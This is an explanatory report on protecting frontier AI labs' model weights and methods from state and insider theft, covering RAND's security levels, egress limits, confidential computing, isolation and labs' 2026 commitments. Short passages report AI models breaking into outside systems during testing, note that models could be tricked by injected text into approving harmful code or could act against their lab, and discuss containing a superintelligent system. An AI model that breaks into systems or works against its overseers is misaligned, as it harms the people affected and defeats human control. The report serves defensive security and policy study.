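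Central management carries a worse risk than an outage, because an intruder who takes over the service that installs programs on every laptop could use it to install malicious ones. The lab should let very few people change the service's settings, and none of them should be able to do so alone.

### Where the basics run out

An intelligence service can get into a phone or laptop without deceiving anyone. DasSarma described an attack on iPhones in which the victim didn't have to tap anything. The phone received a file and tried to decompress an image inside it. The attackers had arranged the compressed data so that the decompression program carried out enough logical operations to make a working computer, which then took over the phone. Security keys don't prevent such an attack, and the manufacturer can't issue an update for a flaw it doesn't know about. DasSarma could think of only two defences,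 keeping anything valuable out of the phone's reach or not having phones, and she considered both very hard to impose on a company of any size.

These measures also do little against people with legitimate access. Ding, for example, used his own login. An employee may also befriend someone at a party and later let them into the building, where the guest plugs a device into a computer. DasSarma said that such social attacks are always the most often successful.

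Software now needs logins as well. The password used to get into Okta's files in 2023 belonged to an account for software, and a program can't touch a physical security key to prove a login is legitimate. Labs have since put large numbers of AI agents to work on their code and experiments, and each agent needs credentials. A lab can make these expire quickly and limit what they give access to, but they are still strings of characters that someone can copy.

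A small organisation could use Google's business software, its strongest account protection, its cloud and Chromebook laptops. A commenter on Ladish and Heim's essay, who had worked at two of the largest technology companies, estimated that this would give it 80% to 90% of the practical protection that Google's own employees have. The commenter also thought that nobody could keep out a state attacker without help from another state. DasSarma was similarly pessimistic in 2022, saying that if Anthropic produced AGI "in our kitchen", someone would steal it.

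A lab that expects a state to attack it still has good reason to secure its laptops and keys first. Ladish and Heim noted that an attack like the one on iPhones costs its buyers millions of dollars, and each use risks revealing the flaw to the manufacturer, who can then fix it. An intelligence service is unlikely to spend that much if it can get the same files by calling the help desk.

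## What would it take to keep a determined state out?

Once tricking the help desk over the phone stops working, a state determined to get a lab's weights has a reason to spend money on better methods, such as using software flaws nobody else knows about, tampering with equipment before delivery or getting its own people hired. In 2024, RAND described five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and matched each to the class of attacker with the same number.

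| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Single sign-on, antivirus software, updates within weeks | No set number |
| SL2 | Lone professionals | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, outside testing | No set number |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few central copies, no direct reading of the weights, approval by two people | 2 |
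| SL4 | Most ordinary state operations | Separate machines for the weights, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, about 100 security staff | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of the strongest states | A completely isolated network, armed guards, nobody ever alone with the system | 8 |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. An independent layer is a defence that should hold even if all the others have failed. If a state had an even chance of beating each independent layer, it would get through two layers 25% of the time, four 6% of the time and eight 0.4% of the time. Real layers are less independent, because the same staff may maintain several of them and several may run on the same chips.

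RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that some of the work on the higher levels might take years. Jeffrey Ladish, by then head of the non-profit Palisade Research, said in a talk before the full report came out that RAND had suggested some of the research might take as long as five years (*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish, 2024).

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project begun in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is mainly for a lab that is about to automate AI research, and notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If both dates hold, the defences will be ready at about the time labs first need them, or slightly late.

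### Fewer copies, fewer people

RAND's simplest measure is to keep fewer copies of the weights. At SL3, a lab stores them in a small number of central places, and nobody can make another full copy without approval from several people, including a senior executive. This removes one of the easier ways to steal the weights, which is to find a forgotten copy on a badly protected machine. But people and programs still need access to the remaining copies to do useful work with them.

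In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo calculated how the risk of a leak depends on the number of people who could leak the weights. If a chief executive is 98% sure that each of 50 employees would never do so, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so there is almost a two-thirds chance of at least one leaker. With 20 people the chance of a leaker falls to 33%, and with ten to 18%. Nevo doubted that any chief executive could be that sure of 50 people, given what the weights are worth to someone willing to bribe or blackmail.

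Requiring approval from several people helps because a leaker can no longer act alone. On the same assumptions, the chance that a group contains at least two leakers is 26% for 50 people, 6% for 20 and under 2% for 10. The two would also have to find each other, though a state that had recruited both could introduce them.

An attacker can also get around the rule without recruiting anyone, by taking over two employees' computers and using one to approve what the other proposes. At SL4, RAND therefore recommends a wait of at least 24 hours before any change to the code around the weights takes effect, so that the employees have time to notice a change they never made.

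RAND's experts disagreed about how few people should have access. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought such a cut was neither necessary nor feasible. A lab can avoid part of this dispute with narrow interfaces, which are programs that accept a few kinds of request and return a few kinds of answer. At SL3, even authorised researchers must use them. For ordinary use, the interface accepts text and returns text. For further training, a researcher sends in training signals and gets back only what the next step requires.

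An interface to the weights is hard to make narrow enough. A function that returns a single weight can leak the whole model if someone calls it a trillion times. RAND pointed out that much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives full access to the weights, so a lab would have to replace it or confine it to an isolated room. Even a perfect interface would not prevent distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

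### How fast could the weights leave?

A lab can also limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, whoever is sending it. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. At one gigabit per second, sending all of it out takes about 2.2 hours. At 100 kilobytes per second it takes 116 days, and at 10 kilobytes per second it takes more than three years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

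A thief may not need the whole file of model weights to get something dangerous. A copy that stores each weight in half a byte still works fairly well, and in many models only some of the weights are active for any one answer. RAND advises labs to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file.

| Limit on outgoing data | Whole file (1 terabyte) | Half-byte copy (500 gigabytes) | RAND's cautious assumption (100 gigabytes) |
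|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 58 days | 12 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 1.6 years | 116 days |
| 5% of the file per year | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |

The last row is RAND's example for SL4, which requires the limit to be physical, such as a cable that can't carry data any faster. Even an intruder who controls every computer in the room can't send data faster than the cable allows. Unlike most of these measures, the limit works even if nobody notices the theft.

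Some of RAND's other limits are looser than they look. At SL3, it suggests that up to 50 approved accounts could each take out one gigabyte a month. Someone who controlled all 50 could take 50 gigabytes a month, enough to remove a copy of the example model stored at half a byte per parameter in ten months. The SL5 limit for an isolated network is also 50 gigabytes a month, but several people have to review and approve what leaves. Fixed limits like these protect a ten-terabyte model much better than a one-terabyte model.

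A lab with millions of users can't apply such a limit everywhere, because the answers it sells are also outgoing data. A token is about four bytes of text, so a customer who receives 50 tokens a second uses about 200 bytes a second. A limit of 10 kilobytes per second would serve 50 such customers at a time. RAND's figure of 5% a year is about 1.6 kilobytes per second for the example model, which would serve eight. A million simultaneous customers would need 200 megabytes per second, and at that rate the whole file could leave in under an hour and a half.

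Spreading the customers over a thousand sites lowers the rate at each one to 200 kilobytes per second. An intruder at a single site would then need 58 days to copy the file, but an intruder at all of them could take a different thousandth of it from each and finish as quickly as before.

A lab can check that outgoing data looks like ordinary answers, but a patient thief could hide stolen data in text that reads normally. Experts who spoke to RAND disagreed heatedly about limiting how much data can leave. Some called limits incredibly useful and said they needn't get in the way, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. The arithmetic suggests that both sides are partly right, because limits work well on machines used to train or study an unreleased model but badly on machines that serve the public.

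Limiting how much data can leave also depends on the file of model weights being much larger than anything that needs to leave. Thiergart and colleagues say that a lab will need other controls if this stops being true, for instance because a small model becomes dangerous. Such a limit doesn't protect a lab's methods, since the important part can fit in a few sentences.

### Weights that stay encrypted

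For models that serve the public, more depends on the chips. A lab can encrypt the weights on its disks and on the cables between its machines, but today's chips have to decrypt them to calculate with them at a useful speed. During that time, anyone who controls the computer around the chip may be able to read them. Confidential computing is an attempt to close this gap by decrypting the weights only inside a sealed-off part of the processor:

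1. The chip contains a secret key, which its manufacturer built in and no software outside the sealed part can read.
2. When it starts, the chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with this key.
3. The system that holds the encrypted weights checks the signature, and releases the weights only to a genuine chip running approved software.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside the sealed part, computes the answer and lets out nothing else.

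With confidential computing, an administrator with full control of the server sees only encrypted data, as does an intruder who has stolen the administrator's login. The experts who spoke to RAND disagreed about which measures matter most but overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as a strategic next step.

The chips on sale don't yet fully protect a model's weights. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of the protection, and that makers of commercial chips don't promise that their hardware will withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also combine individually approved operations in a way that reveals the weights. Researchers have designed a system, Ascend-CC, that doesn't rely on a separate processor and also checks the order of operations. A lab could instead run only programs verified as safe both alone and in combination.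 This would be more work for the lab, but it wouldn't need the chip maker's help.

New security features take years to design into a chip, so a lab that wants them in 2029 has to persuade the manufacturer now.

At SL5, RAND proposed a stricter protection for models in everyday use, which was to keep the whole model in a tamper-proof box. The model could answer questions and undergo limited further training, but the box could not output the weights. Banks and the companies that vouch for websites keep their most important keys in similar boxes, called hardware security modules, which use a key without ever revealing it. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device for a whole model. Basic questions also remained, including how thousands of these boxes would work together and how a lab would copy a model from one to another when demand rose.

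### What isolation looks like

The Task Force's draft describes a possible SL5 site. The lab's most sensitive work takes place on a network with no outside connection, inside rooms that Thiergart and colleagues call Red Zones. The rooms follow the American rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows. People enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is inside. The rooms contain no cameras, microphones or wireless devices.

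Within this network, the weights are kept in smaller areas called Weight Enclaves. Only tested and signed programs run there, so researchers can't try out a few lines of code there. They run experiments in the wider isolated network, in confined environments with no direct access to the weights. A physical limit on outgoing data separates the enclaves from this wider network.

An isolated network stops an attacker from connecting over the internet, but Stuxnet reached machines that had no internet connection. Anything brought in can carry an attack, and an AI lab has to bring in software, spare parts and enormous amounts of training data. Under the draft, outside data first goes to a separate staging area, where automatic filters and people look for poisoned text or instructions aimed at the lab's models. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best filters available can't reliably stop a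 sophisticated attacker, and they leave open whether any filter will.

Information can also leak through a computer's power use, sound and radio signals. Nevo described how a common form of encryption uses slightly different amounts of electricity for multiplying and for squaring, so someone who measures the power supply can work out the secret key. Researchers have also used a phone's microphone to recover a password from the sound of someone typing it on a nearby computer. SL5 rooms therefore need their own filtered power supply and shielding against radio signals. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing data centre standards rarely require enough of these protections, except for classified work.

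Training may be the hardest practical problem. A very large run can use several data centres at once, which have to keep exchanging adjustments to the weights, and one full set of adjustments can be as large as the weights themselves. The draft keeps each Weight Enclave in a single building and allows no direct network connection between enclaves. Anything above the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites could train separately and exchange disks once a day, but they call this speculative and accept that training across several sites may be infeasible.

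A lab couldn't sell access to a model from this network because the public can't connect to it. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the Task Force with Philip Reiner, had asked in *Security* (Thiergart, 2025) whether a lab could serve a model at all under SL5. The draft partly avoids the question by assuming that the most advanced models will earn a lab more by doing research internally than by answering customers.

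RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings that only run finished models, with the system divided into strictly separate parts. Some of these parts are linked by data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction. A diode that lets questions into the protected area can't carry the answers back, so they need a separate, closely controlled way out. Governments are also beginning to write rules for such buildings. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a first draft from NIST on threats to AI data centres and basic ways to protect them.

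### Suppliers, staff and rehearsals

A state may find it easier to tamper with a lab's equipment than to enter its rooms. Ladish gave the example of the F-35 fighter, whose designs cost more than $50 billion to develop. Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies among its many suppliers and used that access to reach the plans.

AI labs are at least as exposed. Nevo said that the built-in software on AI chips is usually not audited, and that some widely used tools for training models come with a warning not to use them in a secure environment. At SL4, RAND wants auditors to examine the code in every device. At SL5, it wants a lab to accept hardware and software only from itself or an extremely reliable source. Hardly any lab makes its own chips from start to finish, and Thiergart doubts that there is time to move the supply chain onshore.

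The draft standard therefore calls for staff to X-ray important components before using them, and for every link between sites to pass through two encryption devices from different makers, so that a hidden flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. These measures don't cover the chip factory. Someone who alters an AI chip during manufacture could bypass every other protection at the site where it is used.

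RAND's measures against dishonest staff begin at SL3 with background checks, repeated every six months for people near the weights, and a simple way to report odd behaviour. In one US Defense Department study, somebody had noticed a worrying change before the arrest in almost 40% of the convictions for theft by employees. At SL4, RAND adds a programme like the one the American armed forces use for people who handle nuclear weapons. The Task Force proposes five tiers of vetting, with interviews of employees and their references at the top, and calls this the closest a private company can come to a government clearance.

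Vetting creates records that would be dangerous if stolen. Ladish recalled that Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the American government's personnel office, including forms on which applicants for security clearance had listed their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. If a lab collects the same information about its researchers, a foreign intelligence service could steal it and use it to identify whom to blackmail.

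A lab can't count on these defenses unless it tests them. From SL3 on, RAND recommends having an elite outside team attack the lab with ample funding, the system's source code and a real employee's login. At SL4, the lab also runs software alongside the weights that keeps trying to reach the internet, to find any leaks. These tests find the weaknesses that the testers know how to look for, but a state may know of others.

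### Dividing up what people know

A lab can't physically isolate what its researchers remember. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the five levels to algorithmic insights, they made compartmentalisation the central measure, dividing up knowledge so that few people, or none, have all of it. In their insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), they assume that the lab also protects its weights to a suitable level, partly because the weights reveal some of the methods.

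| Level | How the lab divides knowledge | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal division | Monitoring of important computers |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Encrypted communication, exit procedures for leavers |
| ISL3 | Named compartments with access lists and separate confidentiality agreements | Labelled documents, no personal devices, software that flags unusual behaviour |
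| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment, enforced by the operating system | Soundproof rooms, travel rules, no AI coding assistants that run outside the lab |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | Government-style vetting, no remote work, perhaps living quarters on site |

Suppose a training recipe has five important parts and the lab gives each to a different team. A spy in one team, or a hacker with one engineer's login, gets only one part. At ISL3, an administrator with enough privileges might still be able to open all five. The separate encryption at ISL4 should prevent that.

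Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognise that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which makes the ISL5 rule particularly hard to follow. The lab would have to reorganise its research so that hardly anyone needs access to two top compartments, and it might miss discoveries that depend on seeing both. Compartments also do little to protect an insight that is valuable by itself and fits into one sentence.

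The experts in this study agreed on dividing knowledge but not on physical protection. Some from ordinary computer security doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from intelligence work thought them essential. The intelligence experts have presumably seen more of what states do, but they can't publish the evidence, and people tend to recommend the precautions they are used to.

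A lab can protect different assets at different levels. If it thinks that thieves mostly want its weights, it might protect them at SL4 and its methods at ISL2. That would leave it more open to theft of its methods, which helps a well-equipped rival most.

### What needs a government

*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, argues that only a government has the powers that SL5 requires. It points to isolated facilities at secure locations, counterintelligence against foreign infiltration, and forms of physical isolation that companies can't arrange by themselves. The Task Force is less definite. It has written private substitutes for much of this, and lists as an open question whether private vetting can ever be good enough.

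The case for government help is strongest where the law or secrecy keeps companies out. A lab can't see what an intelligence service knows about a job applicant or a planned attack. Only the government and its contractors can use certain NSA-approved encryption devices and a programme of trusted chip factories. Thiergart and colleagues would prefer both if they were available. The case is weaker for buildings, since a company with enough money can pour concrete and install shielding. It would still need official advice on what to shield against.

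*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the former head of RAND's weights study, sets out a two- to three-year American programme. The government would first build small sites that run models but don't train them, then full-scale ones at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, which it would own and operate together with companies. Every three months, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using their real methods, including unknown software flaws, which no commercial testing firm could imitate.

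Nevo also argues that companies won't do enough by themselves. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model and saves it for a war, the lab loses no money in peacetime, so it has little financial reason to look. A lab that spends heavily on security also falls behind competitors that don't. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but said the figure was rough. He thought commercial incentives might get some companies to SL3 or even SL4, but no further.

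Some government security methods don't suit AI labs. According to Thiergart, American security clearances take too long, many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and few leading engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. She wants a new vetting system that could accept foreign researchers. That seems necessary, because a lab that dismissed everyone without a clearance would lose many of the people who produce its insights, and some would take what they know to a rival.

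### What AI changes

The attackers RAND describes need months and whole teams partly because skilled people take a long time to find an unknown flaw. In May 2025, Thiergart called it a milestone that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find such a flaw in Linux, the operating system on most servers. Less than a year later, Claude Mythos Preview was helping defenders find thousands of them. A group that once had to ration the flaws it knew about may now have plenty, and a defence that relies on each attack costing millions of dollars becomes weaker.

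Nevo expects attackers to gain first, even though defenders can run the same models on their own code and see all of it. A criminal can try a new tool the day it appears, whereas a company has to evaluate it, approve it and install fixes for the flaws it finds on systems that can't stop working. The order is partly reversed for a lab that builds the tool, because it can search its own systems before anyone else has access.

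AI may help defenders more if it makes it easier to prove that software has no flaws of a certain kind. In formal verification, someone specifies exactly what a program must never do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program never does it, whatever the input, whereas testing can cover only some inputs. Nevo wants DARPA, the American military's research agency, to develop ways for organisations to use formal verification for advanced AI systems without experts of their own.

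A formal proof covers only the properties someone specified. It can't rule out a tampered chip, sound from the hardware that leaks information, or a bribed engineer. Nevo notes that a leading AI lab can have up to billions of lines of code, which makes its software hard to secure. But a lab doesn't need to verify all of it. If the weights are behind one narrow interface, the program that guards them can be small enough to prove correct. RAND's higher levels already require some verification, of hardware at SL5 and of systems software at ISL5, and these requirements would be easier to meet if proofs took less work.

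Almost every measure here relies on encryption. A state can record a lab's encrypted traffic today and keep it until a quantum computer or a mathematical discovery makes it readable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore include encryption designed to withstand quantum computers at ISL4. A recording of some weights loses most of its value within a few years, but a research plan or a list of employees' secrets may stay useful for longer. Using two encryption devices from different makers doesn't help if both use the same broken method.

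The models inside the isolated network could also undermine its security. An outsider who can get text to a model may be able to trick it into approving a harmful change to the lab's code. A model might also act against the lab for its own reasons. Thiergart and colleagues count this as an insider threat and think defences against states cover much of it, but their first draft has no measures specifically for it. Thiergart doesn't believe any building could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but she hopes strong containment would give people time to find something better.

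### Can anyone meet this standard?

Some of the experts who advised RAND thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states. Past breaches give this view some support. The fighter plans and the personnel files were held by organisations with strong reasons to protect them. Ladish said that most of the targets in leaked NSA documents had never appeared in public reports of attacks, so the known breaches are probably a small part of the total. At the other extreme, a few of RAND's experts thought SL3 was enough against any attacker.

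The pessimists are probably right that nobody can guarantee keeping a determined state out, and SL5 allows for some breaches. RAND defines it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. Ladish thinks the best state hackers can get into almost any target, but must choose among targets because each attack takes so many resources. He still considers the problem more tractable than alignment, because it needs a great deal of money and engineering but no new science.

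How long the defence has to last also matters. Suppose that even an excellent lab has a 20% chance each year of losing its weights to a determined state. The chance of a theft is then 67% over five years, but about 11% over the six months or so before rivals build something similar. A lab that can keep each model safe for those six months has protected most of its lead. But if the model can do serious harm in anyone's hands, six months of security is not enough to protect the public.

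No lab can tell whether its own figure is 20% or 90%, because the attacks that would reveal it are the ones the lab is least likely to notice. Nevo's quarterly exercises would come closest to measuring it, but they would have to use methods that intelligence agencies normally keep secret even from the companies they protect.

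## How well protected are the leading labs, and what must they do?

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. A lab at the third level should withstand criminal groups and dishonest employees, but not most state operations.

### The December ratings

The rating came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter and covers only two companies. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, which carries Reuters' account, says that Reuters could not verify the story and that neither company immediately replied to Reuters. The assessments are not public, so outsiders can't tell how strict the assessors were.

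Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic had acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was not good enough against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced techniques. RAND's SL-3 covers insiders, so Anthropic's admission about them is consistent with a rating slightly below that level. Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the level needed.

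The companies did not dispute the rating in their replies to the Financial Times, at least as Protothema summarises them. Anthropic said that resisting advanced state attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter on which companies and government have to work together. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

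The labs also have more to protect than they did a year ago. Two days before the story appeared, the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although American officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* points out that a hostile state could in theory decrypt a great deal of sensitive Western data if it stole these discoveries or made them itself. A mathematical method can be short enough to memorise, so a cap on outgoing data would not stop someone from stealing it.

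Rosen said a higher rating would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

### What Anthropic has changed

Four days before the ratings became public, Anthropic had announced its largest security effort so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers need to slow down enough to get through the present stage safely. Anthropic has therefore postponed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next leading model from November to January at the earliest.

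Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time.

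Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* is the fullest account of the security work. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters where it will train and run its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its methods. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders.

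The company also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain, but an intruder with a similarly capable model would probably have found many to exploit before the repairs. Amodei said AI-driven searches were finding flaws on this scale across the industry, so other labs that have not searched as hard probably have a similar number left to fix.

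Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. This reduces the number of suppliers through which an attacker could reach the lab, the way Russian intelligence reached SolarWinds' customers. But the new code will also have flaws, and no users outside the lab to find and report them.

The delay helps security because nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist yet. If the restricted clusters are ready in January, the next model's weights can stay inside them from the start of training. The delay doesn't protect the models Anthropic has already trained, including some it considers too dangerous for general release.

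Much of the programme is older than the essay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April, when the security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough to be worth stealing, even for well-funded attackers. Anthropic was also running so many AI agents internally that its usual ways of controlling and monitoring access no longer suited them.

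The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating.

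These are the right measures, and several come from the lower half of RAND's list, but the company still has far to go. A default block on outgoing traffic is normally a software setting, which an intruder with enough control can change. RAND's fourth level requires a physical limit that no administrator can remove through software. The effect of reducing the number of accounts is also hard to judge without knowing how many remain.

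Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed Anthropic's earlier pauses but told Fortune (2026) that "serious preventative controls" still seemed to be missing across the industry. A letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office more sharply criticizes how long the company took to detect that Claude models had broken into outside systems. The earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

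The letter concerns models in a test environment, and Anthropic says its internal security played no part in those incidents. But for three months the company had the records and didn't know what was in them, which matters for theft too. A lab that keeps good logs but doesn't read them would learn of a stolen model about as late as a lab with no logs.

### What the labs have promised

Most leading developers publish a policy that calls for stronger security as models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and had reached the ninth by July 2026. The early versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did.

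Anthropic abandoned that principle in February 2026. The July 8 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic thinks that any developer of such a model should probably have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". For its own models of this kind, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to a wider range of uses.

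Anthropic's reason is that if a careful lab stops by itself, the least careful labs set the pace. But the company promises to follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The weakness is that each developer can wait for another to go first, like the firms in the racing models.

Under the policy, a developer would also not have to defend its weights against states and companies that had joined a credible industry-wide safety regime. If China joined such a regime, the required level of security could fall. This makes some sense if the danger is carelessness, but much less if it is espionage for military advantage.

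The change matters because Anthropic may soon reach its most demanding threshold, automated research. One test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include AI doing the research. According to WPXI, METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely thanks to AI. That is close to Anthropic's test but doesn't settle whether it has been met, because the test covers abilities as a whole and compares their progress with the pace before AI helped much. Under the industry recommendation, a lab past this threshold should be able to stop even the strongest states and its own chief executive from misusing its models.

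Anthropic had also loosened or missed some earlier commitments. In 2023 it promised to publish a fuller list of its security measures once RAND's report was out. RAND published the report in May 2024, but the list had still not appeared when Anthropic rewrote its policy that October. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) finally described how the company had put its third safety level (ASL-3) into practice for the release of Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. Earlier in the month of that release, Anthropic had changed the ASL-3 standard so that it no longer required the company to stop insiders who already had access to systems that process the weights.

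Anthropic now offers a set of public goals instead of a guaranteed level of security. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on October 19, 2026, the company aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. It has redacted parts of the roadmap to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders will have to rely partly on the company's own account of the result. Anthropic says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers.

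The roadmap also shows that Anthropic changed its mind about isolation. In May, it postponed the first phase of its research into extreme security from May 15 to September 30 so that the same people could work on more basic improvements. It had become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes and run real workloads in them to see how much they would reduce productivity. It had done little on the physical security needed to match, but it planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon.

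A second project deals with tampering. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights, which would expose the kind of secret swap that Tom Davidson worries about. The company also began digitally signing all its internal token traffic. The signatures have so far revealed one very rare and harmless fault.

Other developers have made weaker or less specific promises. The table gives the date of each document because the companies revise them often.

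| Company and document | When stronger protection is due | Attacker to be stopped | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | When a model could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Most attackers, with no guaranteed level | SL4 is only a recommendation to the industry |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework of April 2025 | When a model reaches "High" capability in biology, hacking or AI self-improvement | No class of attacker named | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards |
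| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 | When a model nears one of several critical capability levels | From RAND's SL2 for help with biological weapons to SL4 for automated AI research | Adoption may depend on other companies doing the same |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 | When a model could make a catastrophe possible that would otherwise not be | No class of attacker named | Applies only as far as it is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
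| xAI, Risk Management Framework of August 2025 | Already in force | A motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state | Leaves out states |
| Z.ai, pledge at the Seoul AI summit of May 2024 | No trigger given | Outside attackers and insiders, with no class named | Z.ai published no safety framework by the agreed date of February 2025 |

Google DeepMind is the only one of these companies to match its own thresholds to RAND's levels, which makes its promise the easiest to test. It chose SL2 for its biology and hacking thresholds, a level meant to stop a lone professional hacker. That looks low for a model that a state or a large criminal group would want. xAI is clear about whom its defences should stop, but it finished its framework three months after the May 2025 deadline it had promised to meet.

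Z.ai's pledge covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, which is as much as a developer of open-weight models can sensibly promise. MiniMax later joined the pledge.

At most of these companies, employees decide whether the company has kept its promise. OpenAI has an internal safety group that advises its leadership, and Google DeepMind relies on its own councils. Anthropic requires an outside review of its risk reports once its models are capable enough. It has also given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what Amodei calls "employee-like access", according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

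Outside evaluators are the most useful addition to these policies so far, but security concerns limit their access. thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs are not giving evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Every evaluator with an employee's access is another person a state could bribe, but evaluators need to see the systems that hold the weights to rate how secure those systems are.

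### What California, New York and Europe require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or copying by insiders or outsiders.

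The law sets no minimum level for that protection. A company that promised to stop state attackers could face a penalty for not taking the steps it described, but one that promised very little and kept its word would not. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* fairly calls the act "relatively light touch transparency legislation".

It also gives companies a reason to separate their ambitions from their legal commitments. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law alongside its scaling policy. thezvi takes this as proof that a company will file one document for the law and keep its real policy in another. Anthropic says it wants to keep the scaling policy focused on its most important measures and deal with legal requirements elsewhere. Either way, a customer or legislator who reads the better-known scaling policy may not be reading the document that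 the state can enforce.

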